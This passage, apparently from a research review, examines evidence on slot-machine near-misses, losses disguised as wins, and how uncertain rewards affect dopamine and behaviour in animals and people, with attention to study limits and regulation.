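Other animal studies mostly agree with theirs. Winstanley and colleagues (2011) trained rats to press one lever to play and another to collect winnings. Rats that had seen near-misses did not keep playing longer once the rewards stopped. They did often press the collect lever after a near-miss, which triggered a time-out. They seem to have mistaken near-misses for wins without playing more because of them. In two further studies, pigeons preferred options without near-misses.

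Evidence from casinos is scarce. Sundali and colleagues (2012) analysed the records of 36 people playing electronic roulette and found no sign that near-misses led them to play longer or place more bets. Near-misses did influence where people placed the next bet, with some moving away from the number they had just missed and others moving towards it.

### Arousal, frustration and the urge to play

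Results are more consistent when researchers measure how players react to a near-miss. Barton and colleagues' review included ten studies that measured skin conductance, which rises with arousal, and most of them found a response to near-misses. Heart rate findings were less consistent, with two studies finding that it slowed, two that it sped up and two that it did not change.

In the best-known experiment on the urge to play, by Clark and colleagues (2009), people rated near-misses as less pleasant than other losses but said that near-misses made them want to continue more. Brain scans showed increased activity in the striatum and the insula, regions that also respond to wins. In a later study of patients with brain injuries, Clark and colleagues found that near-misses increased motivation to play in patients with damage to the amygdala but not in those with damage to the insula. This suggests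 that the insula is needed for this increase, which brain scans of healthy people could not have established.

Barton and colleagues' review does not support their claim of a "consistent finding" that machines with near-misses encourage or extend play. Three studies, including those by Kassinove and Schare and by Côté and colleagues, found longer sessions, but three others found no effect on how many times people gambled. One study found that near-misses increased the size of the next bet, one found a decrease, and one found no change.

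In *Neurophysiological Correlates of Near-Wins in Gambling*, Dores, Peixoto and colleagues (2024) reviewed 15 studies of the brain's electrical responses to near-wins and found the results too inconsistent to support a definitive conclusion. Only 57 of the 443 participants were problem gamblers.

Hultman, Vadlin and colleagues (2022), in *Autonomic responses during Gambling*, tested 270 Swedes aged 18 to 22 on a two-reel game. The player chose a symbol on the left reel and won if the right reel stopped on the same one. Near-misses caused slightly more arousal than other losses, but people's wish to continue, rated from 0 to 10, was almost the same after near-misses (4.13) as after other losses (4.11). The rating depended on the kind of near-miss. It was 4.36 when the matching symbol stopped one place short of the payline, but 3.90, lower than for an ordinary loss, when the symbol stopped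 one place past it. If the same is true of slot machines, a manufacturer who makes the blanks on both sides of the jackpot symbol come up more often will produce some near-misses that encourage players to continue and some that discourage them.

In *Derived Relations and Attentional Bias for Near-Misses in Slot Machines*, Grant and Provost (2025) trained 24 recreational gamblers to associate near-misses with either the word "loss" or the word "almost," then tracked their eyes during a simulated game. The "loss" group showed less bias towards looking at near-misses. This may be useful for treatment, but the study measured where people looked, so it doesn't show whether they would have stopped playing any sooner.

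### Testing the urge against behaviour

Stange and Dixon (2020), in *Scratch Card Near-Miss Outcomes Increase the Urge to Gamble*, registered their predictions in advance and measured both the urge to gamble and gambling behaviour in the same people. They gave 137 students two scratch cards each. Everyone won 5 dollars on the first card. On the second, half got a near-miss, with two of the three symbols needed for the 100-dollar top prize, while the rest got an ordinary loss. The students could then keep the 5 dollars or spend it on another card.

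On a scale from 0 to 100, the urge to gamble averaged 35 after the near-miss and 26 after the ordinary loss. Both groups had averaged about 30 just before, so the near-miss raised the urge and the loss lowered it. But fewer students bought another card after the near-miss (11 of 69, or 16%) than after the loss (14 of 68, or 21%). The sample was too small to rule out a modest effect, as the near-miss might plausibly have raised purchases by as much as 8 percentage points or lowered them by as much as 18. Each student also saw only one near-miss, whereas a slot machine player may see hundreds.

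In an earlier experiment by the same group, another card cost only 2 of the 5 dollars. Near-misses did not significantly increase purchases there either, but people who felt a stronger urge after a near-miss were more likely to buy. Stange and Dixon did not find this link at the higher price. A single spin on a slot machine is usually cheap, and they suggest that a passing urge may be enough to prompt a cheap bet but not one that risks all of a person's winnings.

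The strongest recent evidence that near-misses affect behaviour comes from *The near-miss effect in online slot machine gambling* (Palmer, Ferrari and Clark, 2024). In each of a series of preregistered experiments, between 148 and 172 people recruited online played a simulated three-reel game with near-misses on a third of the spins. After a near-miss, people wanted to continue more than after other losses, started the next spin sooner and increased their bets. Palmer (2022) explains in his thesis on the same experiments, *The near-miss effect in online slot-machine gambling*, that the faster play replicates a finding from a 2013 experiment.

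These results are compatible with the scratch-card study and with Pisklak and colleagues' null results, because Palmer and colleagues measured the speed and size of the next bet, while the other researchers measured whether people kept betting. The evidence so far is consistent with near-misses changing the next few seconds of play but not when the player stops.

### If near-misses do not keep people playing

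Faster play and larger bets both raise the average hourly loss, though the increase may be small. If players bet 6% more after near-misses and a third of their spins are near-misses, their average stake rises by about 2%. Someone who stops after an hour would lose more, while someone who stops after losing a fixed sum would lose the same amount in less time.

Near-misses are poor evidence that slot machines make people want what they do not enjoy ("wanting without liking"). Clark and colleagues appeared to show this in 2009, when they found that people disliked near-misses but wanted to play more after them. Palmer and colleagues tried to replicate both findings and confirmed only the increased desire to play. Their participants rated near-misses as more pleasant than other losses, and a second experiment gave the same result.

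These studies may also have tested the wrong people to find an effect on persistence. Only one of Stange and Dixon's students scored as a problem gambler. A student with ordinary self-control can feel a slightly stronger urge and still keep the 5 dollars, but people who struggle to stop gambling may not be able to. Some brain-imaging studies in Barton and colleagues' review found stronger responses to near-misses in problem gamblers, though these responses could be a result of years of gambling rather than a cause of it. In the University of Alberta's *Near misses on slot machines may not encourage continued gambling*, Pisklak asks other researchers to test problem gamblers. A stronger urge may also be unpleasant for people who resist it, particularly if they are trying to quit.

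A ban on engineered near-misses would currently be hard to justify on the ground that they prolong gambling. Regulators have a better argument, which is that the reels mislead players about the odds. This objection holds even if near-misses never lead anyone to play an extra spin. Near-misses also occur without anyone designing them, and in King-Parker and Sharman's simulations of roulette they made up 0% to 64% of spins, depending on how the player bet. But a roulette player can work out the odds by counting the numbers on the wheel. A player who counted the stops on the slot machine in the example would expect the jackpot once in 10,648 spins, when the true figure is once in 262,144.

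## Losses disguised as wins

In a loss disguised as a win, the machine pays back less than the player staked but accompanies the payment with lights and music, as it would for a real win. These spins are harder to recognise as losses than near-misses, which players know have lost. Many players misjudge them, but it is much less certain that the mistake makes players gamble for longer or lose more money.

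### Betting on many lines

A modern video slot machine typically has five reels and shows three symbols on each. Paylines run across this grid from left to right, some straight and others zigzag, and the player can bet on one line or many. Each line is a separate bet with its own prizes. After the spin, the machine adds up the payouts from the lines.

In their paper on dark flow, Dixon and colleagues give the example of a player who bets 1 cent on each of 20 lines and gets 15 cents back. The spin cost 20 cents, so the player has lost 5. But the machine animates the winning symbols and plays a winning sound, whereas it would have gone quiet if all 20 lines had lost.

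Adding lines does not change the average share of the stake that the machine returns. Harrigan, Dixon and colleagues (2011), in *The maximum rewards at the minimum price*, demonstrate this with an imaginary machine small enough to check by hand. Its reels have three, three and four symbols, which makes 36 equally likely outcomes. If each outcome comes up once, a player who bets 1 credit on a single line stakes 36 credits and gets 33 back, from four winning spins. A player who bets 1 credit on each of the five lines stakes 180 credits and gets 165 back. The return is 91.7% either way, but with five lines the machine signals a win on 18 outcomes instead of four, and 13 of those 18 pay less than the 5 credits staked.

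Harrigan and colleagues also played 10,000 spins on a real machine, Money Storm, betting on one line for half of them and on 20 lines for the rest.

| Result on Money Storm | One line | 20 lines |
|---|---|---|
| Real wins | 15.4% of spins | 18.2% of spins |
| Losses disguised as wins | None | 29.7% of spins |
| All celebrated spins | 15.4% | 47.8% |
| Share of stakes returned | 90.5% | 90.5% |

More than nine-tenths of the extra celebrations were for spins that lost money. The pattern is less extreme on another machine, Lucky Larry's Lobstermania. *Losses disguised as wins in modern multi-line video slot machines* (Dixon, Harrigan and colleagues, 2010) draws on that machine's design documents, which the researchers obtained through a freedom of information request. Playing 15 lines instead of one raises real wins from 5.1% to 14.2% of spins, and disguised losses from zero to 18.4%.

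The 20-line game on Money Storm also cost far more to play. Harrigan and colleagues bet 1 credit on every line, and over 5,000 spins they lost 475 credits with one line and 9,496 with 20. A player who instead divides the same total stake among more lines loses the same amount on average, with smaller swings. Someone with a limited budget could reasonably want smaller swings, so a preference for many lines does not prove that a player mistakes losses for wins.

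Many players bet the minimum on the maximum number of lines. Harrigan and colleagues suggest three reasons: players like frequent rewards, choosing the lines gives them a sense of control, and anyone who bets on a single line keeps seeing winning combinations on the lines they didn't bet on. The last reason would apply even if the machine never presented a loss as a win.

Multiline betting produces small payouts on a few lines, but designers choose whether the machine celebrates them. At least some designers understood the effect of doing so. Dixon and colleagues quote two whom Schüll had interviewed. Randy Adams of Anchor Gaming described players who feel they are winning all the time while they put in 25 and get 15 back, and Nathan Leland of Silicon Gaming said that "positive reinforcement hides loss."

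### How players react

Dixon and colleagues tested whether people respond to disguised losses as they do to wins. They recruited 46 students who had not played a casino slot machine in the past year and gave each $200 to play on a real Lobstermania machine, betting $3.75 a spin across all 15 lines. The researchers measured arousal through skin conductance in the seconds after each result. In the 40 usable recordings, the responses to real wins and disguised losses did not differ significantly, and both were larger than the responses to plain losses. Heart rate, however, slowed more after real wins than after either kind of loss.

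Lights and music might arouse even a player who knows that the spin lost, so a skin-conductance response is weak evidence that the player mistook the loss for a win. In their review, Barton and colleagues also describe three skin-conductance studies of disguised losses, and only two found a response.

Pauses between spins are another measure, because players usually wait longer after a win than after a loss. *Measuring Gamblers' Behaviour to Show That Negative Sounds Can Reveal the True Nature…* (Scarfe, Stange and Dixon, 2020) summarises an experiment that used this measure, from *The allure of multi‐line games in modern slot machines* (Dixon, Graydon and colleagues, 2014). Participants played 250 spins on a one-line game at 1 cent a spin and 250 on a 20-line game at 20 cents. A payout of 2 cents was a gain of 1 cent in the first game and a loss of 18 cents in the second, but people paused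 equally long after both. They may have felt equally rewarded, or they may have been waiting for the same short celebration to finish.

Asking players how often they won tests the belief more directly. In *The Impact of Sound in Modern Multiline Video Slot Machine Play* (Dixon, Harrigan and colleagues, 2013), 96 gamblers, most of them recruited at the entrance to an Ontario slots venue, played 200 spins with sound and 200 without. Each set contained 28 real wins, 28 disguised losses and 144 plain losses. The gamblers estimated that they had won more than they wagered on an average of 36 spins with sound and 33 without. Moderate-risk and problem gamblers gave higher estimates than the others.

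If the players had counted every disguised loss as a win, they would have answered 56. Their average answer of 36 could mean that most people saw through most of the disguised losses, or that a minority counted nearly all of them as wins. In the 2014 experiment, players overestimated their wins only on the multiline game, which is evidence against a general tendency to overestimate uncommon events. In a 2015 experiment with the standard celebratory sounds, most players labelled disguised losses as wins when asked about individual outcomes. These results are good evidence that the celebrations mislead players, though nine of the 11 studies in Barton and colleagues' review came from Canada, most of them from the Waterloo group.

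Some experienced players may fully understand that these small payouts are net losses. Barton and colleagues cite a study in which players deliberately bet on more lines to get more of them in place of complete losses. Others learn this slowly. One elderly man told the Waterloo researchers he had eventually realised that "if I kept on winning, I was going to go broke."

### Changing the sound

If the celebration causes the mistake, changing it should help players recognise their losses. Turning off all the sound in the 2013 experiment lowered the average estimate from 36 to 33, still five above the true number. The animations, which continued, may account for some of the remaining error.

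In *Using Sound to Unmask Losses Disguised as Wins in Multiline Slot Machines*, Dixon, Collins and colleagues (2015) compared three versions of a game among 157 participants. According to Scarfe and colleagues, silencing only the disguised losses made little difference to how often people thought they had won, or to whether they recognised these spins as losses. Playing a "raspberry" noise after disguised and plain losses significantly improved both. Silence may be too weak a signal when the screen still presents the spin as a win.

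Scarfe and colleagues then tested whether a negative sound changes behaviour. In their first experiment, 73 students played 200 spins on a standard game and 200 on a game with a negative sound after every loss, disguised or plain. In the second, 70 students did the same, but the negative sound followed only disguised losses. Each game had 27 real wins and 39 disguised losses.

| Order of play | Estimated wins in first game | Estimated wins in second game |
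|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: standard, then negative sound | 50 | 38 |
| Experiment 1: negative sound, then standard | 46 | 44 |
| Experiment 2: standard, then negative sound | 49 | 38 |
| Experiment 2: negative sound, then standard | 50 | 53 |

The negative sound lowered estimates only for people who had played the standard game first, and even their estimates remained well above 27. Scarfe and colleagues suggest that inexperienced players need a normal game for comparison before they find the negative sound informative. If so, experienced gamblers might benefit more than these students did, but nobody in either experiment was a frequent player. The students also gave both estimates at the end of the session, so the second game could have affected how they remembered the first.

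In both experiments, the negative sound also widened the gap between pauses after disguised losses and pauses after small wins, as expected if players had stopped treating the two alike. It did not consistently narrow the gap between pauses after disguised losses and pauses after plain losses. Among people playing their first game in the second experiment, that gap was the same with either sound.

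Students who started with the negative sound reported as much good feeling as those who started with the standard game. Those who heard it after playing the standard game enjoyed themselves less, apparently because they had got used to the celebrations and then lost them. These results weaken a possible objection from manufacturers that a negative sound spoils the game.

Graydon, Stange and Dixon (2018), in *Losses Disguised as Wins Affect Game Selection on Multiline Slots*, recommend teaching players about disguised losses early in their gambling careers, and point to an animation their group had designed to reduce overestimates of winning. Their own experiment suggests that showing people where a game displays the amounts bet and paid may not remove the appeal of these games. All participants watched a seven-minute tutorial that covered these counters, and many still chose the game with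 disguised losses.

### Choice of game and longer play

In that experiment, 33 students with little gambling experience divided 100 spins as they liked among four games on one screen. Two of the games were set to return 115% of the stakes over 100 spins and two to return 85%. One game in each pair had 14 disguised losses in 100 spins, and the other had none. All four had 19 real wins. The students then rated the games and picked one to continue with.

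| Game | Students who picked it | Average rating out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 115% return, with disguised losses | 19 | 75 |
| 115% return, without | 8 | 53 |
| 85% return, with disguised losses | 5 | 30 |
| 85% return, without | 1 | 41 |

Disguised losses made a winning game more popular with the students. The losing games resemble a real casino's machines over the long run. Among these, the ratings favored the games without disguised losses, but the difference narrowly missed the researchers' threshold for significance. To keep the returns equal, the researchers had to make the real wins larger in the games without disguised losses, so the students were also choosing between frequent small payouts and rarer large ones.

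The students played ten more spins on the game they had chosen. After that, every spin lost, and they could stop when they wanted. Those on the winning game with disguised losses continued for 17 spins on average, compared with 11 on the winning game without disguised losses and 7 on the losing game with them. The differences were not significant, and the groups were too small for a reliable test. The students had also chosen their own games, so the more persistent ones might have preferred a particular game.

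*Gambling despite financial loss* (Graydon, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) tested persistence more directly. As Scarfe and colleagues describe it, players had 100 spins on a game with few, a moderate number or many disguised losses, and could then keep playing for as long as they liked. High-risk gamblers played significantly longer in the moderate condition than in the other two. The researchers suggest that a moderate number breaks up losing streaks without becoming so common that players notice the trick. Kassinove and Schare found a similar peak at a moderate rate of near-misses, but later experiments did not reliably reproduce it, so the finding on disguised losses also needs replication.

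Graydon and colleagues cite a 2016 analysis of records of actual gambling on gaming machines, in which Leino and colleagues found that players were more likely to continue after a disguised loss than after a plain one. But a player who gets back 15 cents of a 20-cent bet has more left to bet than one who gets nothing, and might continue for that reason alone.

Evidence on problem gamblers is also limited. Only two studies in Barton and colleagues' review examined how gambling status changes the response to disguised losses. In one, high-risk gamblers preferred multiline games more strongly than other players did. In the other, problem gamblers showed the same skin conductance response to disguised losses as other participants. Neither study measured how much money disguised losses cost people over months of play.

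Players can enjoy a disguised loss even while mistaking it for a win, so disguised losses are also a poor example of wanting without liking. In a British experiment that Barton and colleagues describe, players who saw disguised losses but no near-misses reported more enjoyment and more motivation to play than players who saw neither. The students in the choice experiment also gave their highest ratings to a game with disguised losses.

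### Banning the celebrations

In October 2021, Britain's Gambling Commission began prohibiting online slots from using sounds or images that suggest a win when the return is equal to or below the stake. The rule is slightly broader than the Waterloo researchers' definition, which counts getting exactly the stake back as a win. The gambling research centre at the University of British Columbia has pointed out that disguised losses also occur in electronic roulette on British betting terminals, where players can place several bets at once.

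The evidence that celebrations mislead players is enough to justify a rule against celebrating disguised losses, even without proof that celebrations prolong gambling. It is harder to predict from the experiments how well the British rule corrects the mistake. Silencing disguised losses did little in the 2015 experiment, but the animations stayed on, and the British rule covers both sounds and images. The Commission also introduced the rule alongside a minimum spin time and a ban on automatic play, so a simple before-and-after comparison could not isolate its effect.

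Removing the celebrations could also make players lose money faster. They pause for longer after a disguised loss than after a plain one, and shorter pauses would mean more spins an hour. A minimum spin time limits this risk, but only for players who would otherwise spin faster than it allows.

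## Laboratory tests of uncertain rewards

A slot machine combines unpredictable payouts with lights, sounds and fast play, so studies of players cannot easily isolate what unpredictability does. In a laboratory, researchers can change only how predictable a reward is. Their experiments, mostly on rats, show that uncertainty makes rats pursue the signals of a reward more vigorously. These experiments are also the main evidence for a common claim about gambling, that uncertainty makes people want a reward more "without added pleasure". But few of them measured pleasure, and some studies of people found that uncertainty increased it.

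### Sign-tracking

In the standard experiment, a metal lever slides into a rat's cage for a few seconds, and then food pellets drop into a dish, whatever the rat does. Some rats, called goal-trackers, go to the dish when the lever appears. Others, called sign-trackers, go to the lever and sniff, press or bite it. Meyer, Lovic and colleagues (2012) pooled data on 1,878 rats in *Quantifying Individual Variation in the Propensity to Attribute Incentive Salience* and found that rats vary widely in this respect.

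Researchers treat sign-tracking as a measure of wanting because the lever itself seems to become attractive. *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty* (Heck, Quertemont and Anselme, 2026) reviews the evidence. Sign-trackers and goal-trackers learn equally well that the lever predicts food, but only sign-trackers show a large surge of dopamine when the lever appears. Blocking dopamine stops rats from becoming sign-trackers but not from becoming goal-trackers.

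In a 2013 experiment that Heck and colleagues cite, Anselme, Robinson and Berridge found that rats did the most sign-tracking (approaching and engaging with a lever that signals food) when the reward was uncertain. They varied whether food came, with a 50% chance each time, and how much came, with one, two or three pellets. Other researchers have found similar effects in pigeons and quail, and a 2025 experiment found more sign-tracking when the time between trials varied unpredictably.

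Robinson, Anselme and colleagues (2014) found in *Initial uncertainty in Pavlovian reward prediction persistently elevates incentive salience* that rats that started with uncertain rewards continued to do more sign-tracking after the uncertainty ended. They also approached cues that rats normally find unattractive. If people respond similarly, a gambler's early experience of a game could still affect them long after the game has become familiar.

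It is less clear that the rats wanted the reward more. Under the usual theory of incentive salience, a cue is attractive because of the reward it predicts, so a less reliable cue should be less attractive. Animals given a choice also almost never prefer an uncertain reward to a certain one. Anselme, who helped run the 2013 experiment, and his co-authors now suggest that uncertainty is a difficulty that makes the animal try harder. Stress hormones could produce this effort and raise dopamine indirectly.

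Alternatively, the animals may be searching for information. Heck and colleagues give the example of a dog whose owner pretends to throw a toy and hides it instead. The dog stops watching the owner's arm and starts sniffing around. A rat that bites an unreliable lever may likewise be trying to find out what brings the food.

If uncertainty makes a cue more attractive, it could draw people to a slot machine. If it only increases effort, it could make them play harder once they have started but would not explain why they chose to play. A gambler can leave the machine, but the rats in these experiments had no other source of food in the cage.

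### Dopamine and the 50% chance

Dopamine neurons fire in a burst when a reward is better than expected and pause when it is worse. Neuroscientists call the difference between the reward received and the reward expected a prediction error. Suppose a cue is followed by one drop of juice half the time. The animal should expect half a drop on average, so the error is +0.5 if the juice comes and −0.5 if it does not. These errors continue however long the animal trains, whereas the error would fall to zero if the juice always came and the animal learned to expect it.

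In 2003 Fiorillo, Tobler and Schultz reported a second, slower signal. *Explicit neural signals reflecting reward uncertainty*, a later paper from the same group, describes the experiment. Two macaques learned that each of five pictures meant a different chance of getting juice two seconds later (0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%). The neurons' initial burst grew with the chance of juice. Firing then climbed gradually until the outcome, most steeply at 50%, less at 25% and 75%, and little or not at all when the outcome was certain.

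For a reward of fixed size with probability *p*, uncertainty in the sense of variance is proportional to:

*p* × (1 − *p*)

The variance is 0.25 when the chance of reward is 50%, about 0.19 at 25% or 75%, and zero at 0% or 100%. The climb in firing follows the same ranking. Fiorillo and colleagues proposed that the extra dopamine "could contribute to the rewarding properties of gambling." They were suggesting that uncertainty might be rewarding, which is different from saying it produces wanting without pleasure.

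*Dopamine, uncertainty and TD learning* proposes instead that the climb comes from averaging across trials. Dopamine neurons fire slowly at rest, so they can speed up much more than they can slow down, and a negative error changes their firing less than a positive error of the same size. If negative errors register at a quarter of their true size, then at a 50% chance of reward, half the trials have an error of +0.5 and half register as −0.125, for an average of about +0.19. At 25% or 75% the average is about +0.14, and at 0% or 100% it is zero. The average has exactly the same shape as the formula for uncertainty, even though no neuron has signalled uncertainty.

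This account attributes the climb in firing before the outcome to the way learning spreads backwards in time. After a win, the animal raises its expectations for the moments leading up to the juice, and after a loss it lowers them. When rewards are unpredictable, these adjustments never settle, leaving small errors throughout the wait, mostly near the end. These errors look like a steady climb when averaged over many trials. If the firing truly signalled uncertainty, it should climb on each trial, whereas the averaging account predicts scattered bursts and dips.

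Some neurons elsewhere in the brain seem to track uncertainty. *A neural network for information seeking* reports that cells in three connected regions of monkeys' brains responded more to uncertainty than to the value of the reward, and that their activity built up until the uncertain outcome. The monkeys may have been anticipating the moment when they would find out. This could help explain the appeal of spinning reels, but wanting to know the result is different from wanting the prize, and neither is a measure of how pleasant the wait is.

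Under either interpretation, wins keep producing dopamine bursts because the player can never fully predict them. Researchers disagree about whether waiting for the result also raises dopamine.

Researchers have used the 50% peak to link these findings to slot machines. Zack, Featherstone and colleagues (2014) note in *Chronic exposure to a gambling-like schedule of reward predictive stimuli* that one commercial machine paid something on 45.8% of spins. That figure includes any payouts smaller than the stake, so whether such a machine is close to the peak depends on whether the brain treats these disguised losses as rewards.

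The peak also depends on the size of the reward staying the same. Casinos usually offer bigger prizes at longer odds. In the earlier example, one machine pays 9 dollars on 1 spin in 10 and the other pays 90 dollars on 1 spin in 100. Both return the same amount on average, but the second machine's payouts have 11 times the variance. If variance attracted gamblers, rare jackpots would attract them more than a prize on half of all spins, which the monkey experiment did not test.

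### Variable rewards and amphetamine

The dopamine system can become sensitised, meaning it responds more strongly after repeated stimulation. Amphetamine releases dopamine and makes rats run around, so researchers test for sensitisation by measuring how much rats run after a dose. In an experiment by Singer and colleagues, summarised by Zack and colleagues, rats pressed a lever for saccharin in 55 daily one-hour sessions. One group earned it on every 20th press and the other after a varying number of presses that averaged 20. When the researchers later gave both groups a small dose of amphetamine, the variable group moved 50% more than the fixed group. After an injection of salt water, the two groups moved the same amount.

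Zack and colleagues tested whether uncertain rewards affect rats that don't have to work for them. The rats saw a light that signalled sugar water with a fixed probability. After 15 sessions, rats with a 50% chance of sugar ran more on amphetamine than rats that always got it and rats that got it without a light. The results of a second experiment were less clear. At the higher dose, the 50% group did not stand out, and rats with a 25% chance were the most active in the last two sessions. At the lower dose, the 50% group ran more than the same two comparison groups, but only after all the rats had been through a course of amphetamine. The researchers describe the effects across three experiments as modest but consistent. The size of the effects is uncertain because each group had only eight rats.

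In the second experiment, rats poked their noses into the feeder most often when the chance of sugar was 75% or 100%, and less often at 50%. The signal light was inside the feeder, so they could not approach the signal without approaching the food. In other studies, uncertainty also made goal-trackers visit the food dish less. This suggests a limit to the sign-tracking results, since uncertainty may increase pursuit mainly when the signal is separate from the food.

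Earning variable rewards also affects how hard rats later work for a drug. *Unpredictable Drug Access and its Relevance for Substance Use Disorders*, a 2025 review, describes experiments by Mascia and colleagues in which rats first earned saccharin on a fixed or a variable ratio. Later, they could press a lever for amphetamine, and each dose required more presses than the last. The rats trained on the variable ratio took more amphetamine. While working for saccharin, they had also released more dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward circuit, especially when the ratio was high.

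These experiments are good evidence that unpredictable rewards can change how the dopamine system responds later. They are weaker evidence about compulsive gambling, because the researchers measured running and drug-taking, not whether the rats became unable to give up an unpredictable reward.

### Lights and sounds that accompany wins

Casino machines mark wins with lights and music. In *Audiovisual cues must be predictable and win-paired to drive risky choice*, Hathaway, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested six versions of a gambling task, each on 28 to 32 rats. The rats chose among four holes. Two offered larger prizes but also longer and more frequent time-outs, during which the rat could not play, so rats that preferred them earned fewer sugar pellets overall. The versions differed only in their lights and sounds.

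The researchers scored each rat by subtracting its percentage of risky choices from its percentage of safe ones. A 20-point fall in the score therefore means risky choices rose by 10 percentage points.

| When lights and sounds played | Change in risky choices, compared with no lights or sounds |
|---|---|
| On wins, most elaborate for the largest prizes | +23 percentage points |
| On wins, simplest for the largest prizes | +13 |
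| On wins and losses | +26 |
| On a random half of trials | −2 (not significant) |
| On losses only | −11 |

Random cues had no significant effect, so extra stimulation was not enough to increase risk-taking; the lights and sounds had to accompany wins reliably. The rats still took more risks when the cues also played on losses, and Hathaway and colleagues suggest that the cues may have disguised those losses as wins. Playing them only on losses made the rats more cautious, much as a negative sound helps some slot machine players recognise their losses.

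The researchers fitted learning models to the rats' early choices to see what had changed. In the simplest model, a rat gives each hole a value and lowers it by some fraction after a loss. One loss lowers a value of 2 pellets to 1.6 if the fraction is 20%, but only to 1.9 if it is 5%. The estimated fraction was lower in the versions of the task with win-paired cues than in the version with cues on losses alone. The cues seem to have made rats learn less from their losses, rather than more from their wins. But differences in this fraction among individual rats explained only about 2 to 3% of the variation in their later risk-taking.

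Signals can even make an uncertain reward preferable to a certain one. In *Gambling-like behavior in pigeons*, Smith, Beckmann and Zentall (2017) offered birds a choice between a large uncertain reward and a smaller certain one. Birds that saw a "jackpot" signal before each large reward kept choosing the uncertain option as losses became more likely, while those that saw an uninformative signal shifted toward the certain option, as usual. Animals' general dislike of uncertain rewards may therefore be a poor guide to how they would respond to a slot machine.

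Hathaway and colleagues cite an earlier study in which win-paired lights and sounds also increased risky choices in people. The effect may depend on age. *When cues take the wheel*, a 2026 review, reports that adolescent rats take more risks than adults, but win-paired cues do not further increase the adolescents' risk-taking. Hathaway and colleagues tested only male rats, which they call a significant limitation.

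### Whether uncertainty adds pleasure

None of the studies described so far measured pleasure. The sign-tracking studies counted approaches to a lever, the amphetamine studies measured running and drug-taking, and the gambling task recorded choices. In the monkey experiment, the animals licked more when juice was more likely, which shows what they expected, not how much they enjoyed it.

The evidence that uncertain rewards increase wanting without adding pleasure is indirect. Uncertainty raises dopamine, and other experiments have found that changing dopamine alters wanting but not rats' facial reactions to sweet tastes, a measure of pleasure. If uncertainty acted only through dopamine, it should increase wanting alone. But it may also act through stress, curiosity or relief, any of which could change how the experience feels. To test the claim directly, researchers would need to record the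 facial reactions of rats that received the same food on certain and uncertain schedules.

Some studies show that rats can keep pursuing a reward after it has lost some of its value. *Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation* found that sign-trackers kept approaching the lever after the food had become less appealing. This result doesn't show that uncertainty caused the rats to persist.

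Hathaway and colleagues let rats eat sugar pellets freely for an hour before a gambling task. Risk-preferring rats changed their choices if they had trained without win-paired cues, but not if they had trained with the standard cues. Each of these groups had only seven rats. All the rats took longer to choose and completed fewer trials, so they did want the pellets less, but the cues kept the risk-preferring rats from changing their choices.

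Researchers have asked people about pleasure directly, and some of the results contradict the claim. In three experiments, Wilson, Centerbar and colleagues (2005), in *The Pleasures of Uncertainty*, gave people a pleasant surprise, such as a dollar coin attached to a card. People's good mood lasted longer when the text on the card was hard to understand. The researchers propose that working out why something good happened makes it feel ordinary. Other people, asked to predict their reactions, overwhelmingly preferred certainty and tended to think it would make them happier. They did not want the option that would have given them more pleasure, which is the reverse of wanting without liking.

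In that study, people were uncertain about the meaning of a gift they already had. Shen, Fishbach and Hsee (2015), in *The Motivating-Uncertainty Effect*, studied uncertainty about the reward itself. People put more effort, time and money into earning a payment that was equally likely to be 1 or 2 dollars than into earning 2 dollars for certain, although the uncertain payment averaged only 1.50 dollars. In one experiment, described in Lab Manager's *Uncertain Reward More Motivating than Sure Thing, Study Finds*, students had two minutes to drink a large amount of water, and more of them finished it for the uncertain payment.

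Shen and her co-authors attribute the extra effort to excitement. They found this effort only when people focused on pursuing the reward, not on the reward itself. This resembles a gambler who enjoys pursuing the prize, rather than the prize itself, but would not choose the bet on reflection.

The effect can also apply to repeated behaviour. *The Fun and Function of Uncertainty* (Shen, Hsee and Talloen, 2018) reports four experiments with real payoffs in which people repeated an action more often when the incentive was uncertain, even if a certain incentive would have paid better. Shen and colleagues attribute this partly to the lift people get from finding out the result. These findings show that stronger pursuit of an uncertain reward is not, on its own, a sign of wanting without enjoyment, but the participants in the water experiment could only gain, so the findings can't establish that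 hours of losing bets are pleasant.

Casino lights and sounds pose a similar problem because they could increase both risk-taking and pleasure. Hathaway and colleagues cite evidence that they make gambling more enjoyable, particularly for pathological gamblers.

### Gambling disorder and dopamine drugs

Brain scans of people with gambling problems fit parts of the sensitisation theory. In a study by Boileau and colleagues that Zack and colleagues describe, male pathological gamblers released more dopamine than healthy men after taking amphetamine. The difference was in parts of the striatum that researchers associate more with habits. The groups did not differ in the limbic striatum, where this increase usually appears in animal studies of sensitisation, though gamblers with more severe symptoms released more dopamine there.

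Scans like these cannot show whether gambling changed the men's brains or their brains made them more likely to gamble. The comparison with drug addiction is also imperfect, because people dependent on drugs usually release less dopamine than others in such tests.

*The Iowa Gambling Task and the three fallacies of dopamine* reports a result closer to the uncertainty hypothesis. People with gambling disorder chose cards from several decks, some better than others. Dopamine release was greatest in those who chose the better decks at an intermediate rate, and lower in those who chose them rarely or nearly always. This is the same inverted U as in the monkeys, but it comes from comparing different people rather than from changing how uncertain the rewards were.

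Some Parkinson's patients develop compulsive urges to gamble while taking dopamine drugs, which is stronger evidence that dopamine can cause compulsive gambling. But the drugs can also lead to compulsive shopping or eating, where the rewards are much more predictable. So these cases support a link between dopamine and wanting, but they don't show that uncertainty has a special role.

*Amphetamine Sensitization Alters Reward Processing in the Human Striatum and Amygdala* reports an experiment in which researchers gave healthy volunteers repeated doses of amphetamine and then scanned them during a gambling task. Activity during anticipation rose in part of the striatum, while the amygdala responded less to the outcome. This looks like more wanting and less liking, but the amygdala does more than register pleasure, and the volunteers did not respond faster for rewards. The changes were also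 caused by a drug, so they do not show that unpredictable rewards would have the same effect.

### From rats to people

Experiments on how uncertainty affects people have mostly measured attention. In a typical task, six shapes appear on a screen and the participant has to find a diamond. One of the other shapes is a coloured circle, and its colour shows how many points a correct answer can earn. The best strategy is to ignore the circle. Heck and colleagues report that a colour that could mean either 500 or 10 points draws people's eyes more than colours with a predictable meaning. The effect still appeared in a 2025 study in which the researchers told participants that the colour predicted nothing. In some experiments it faded after the first block of trials, whereas in rats the effect of uncertainty on sign-tracking usually persists.

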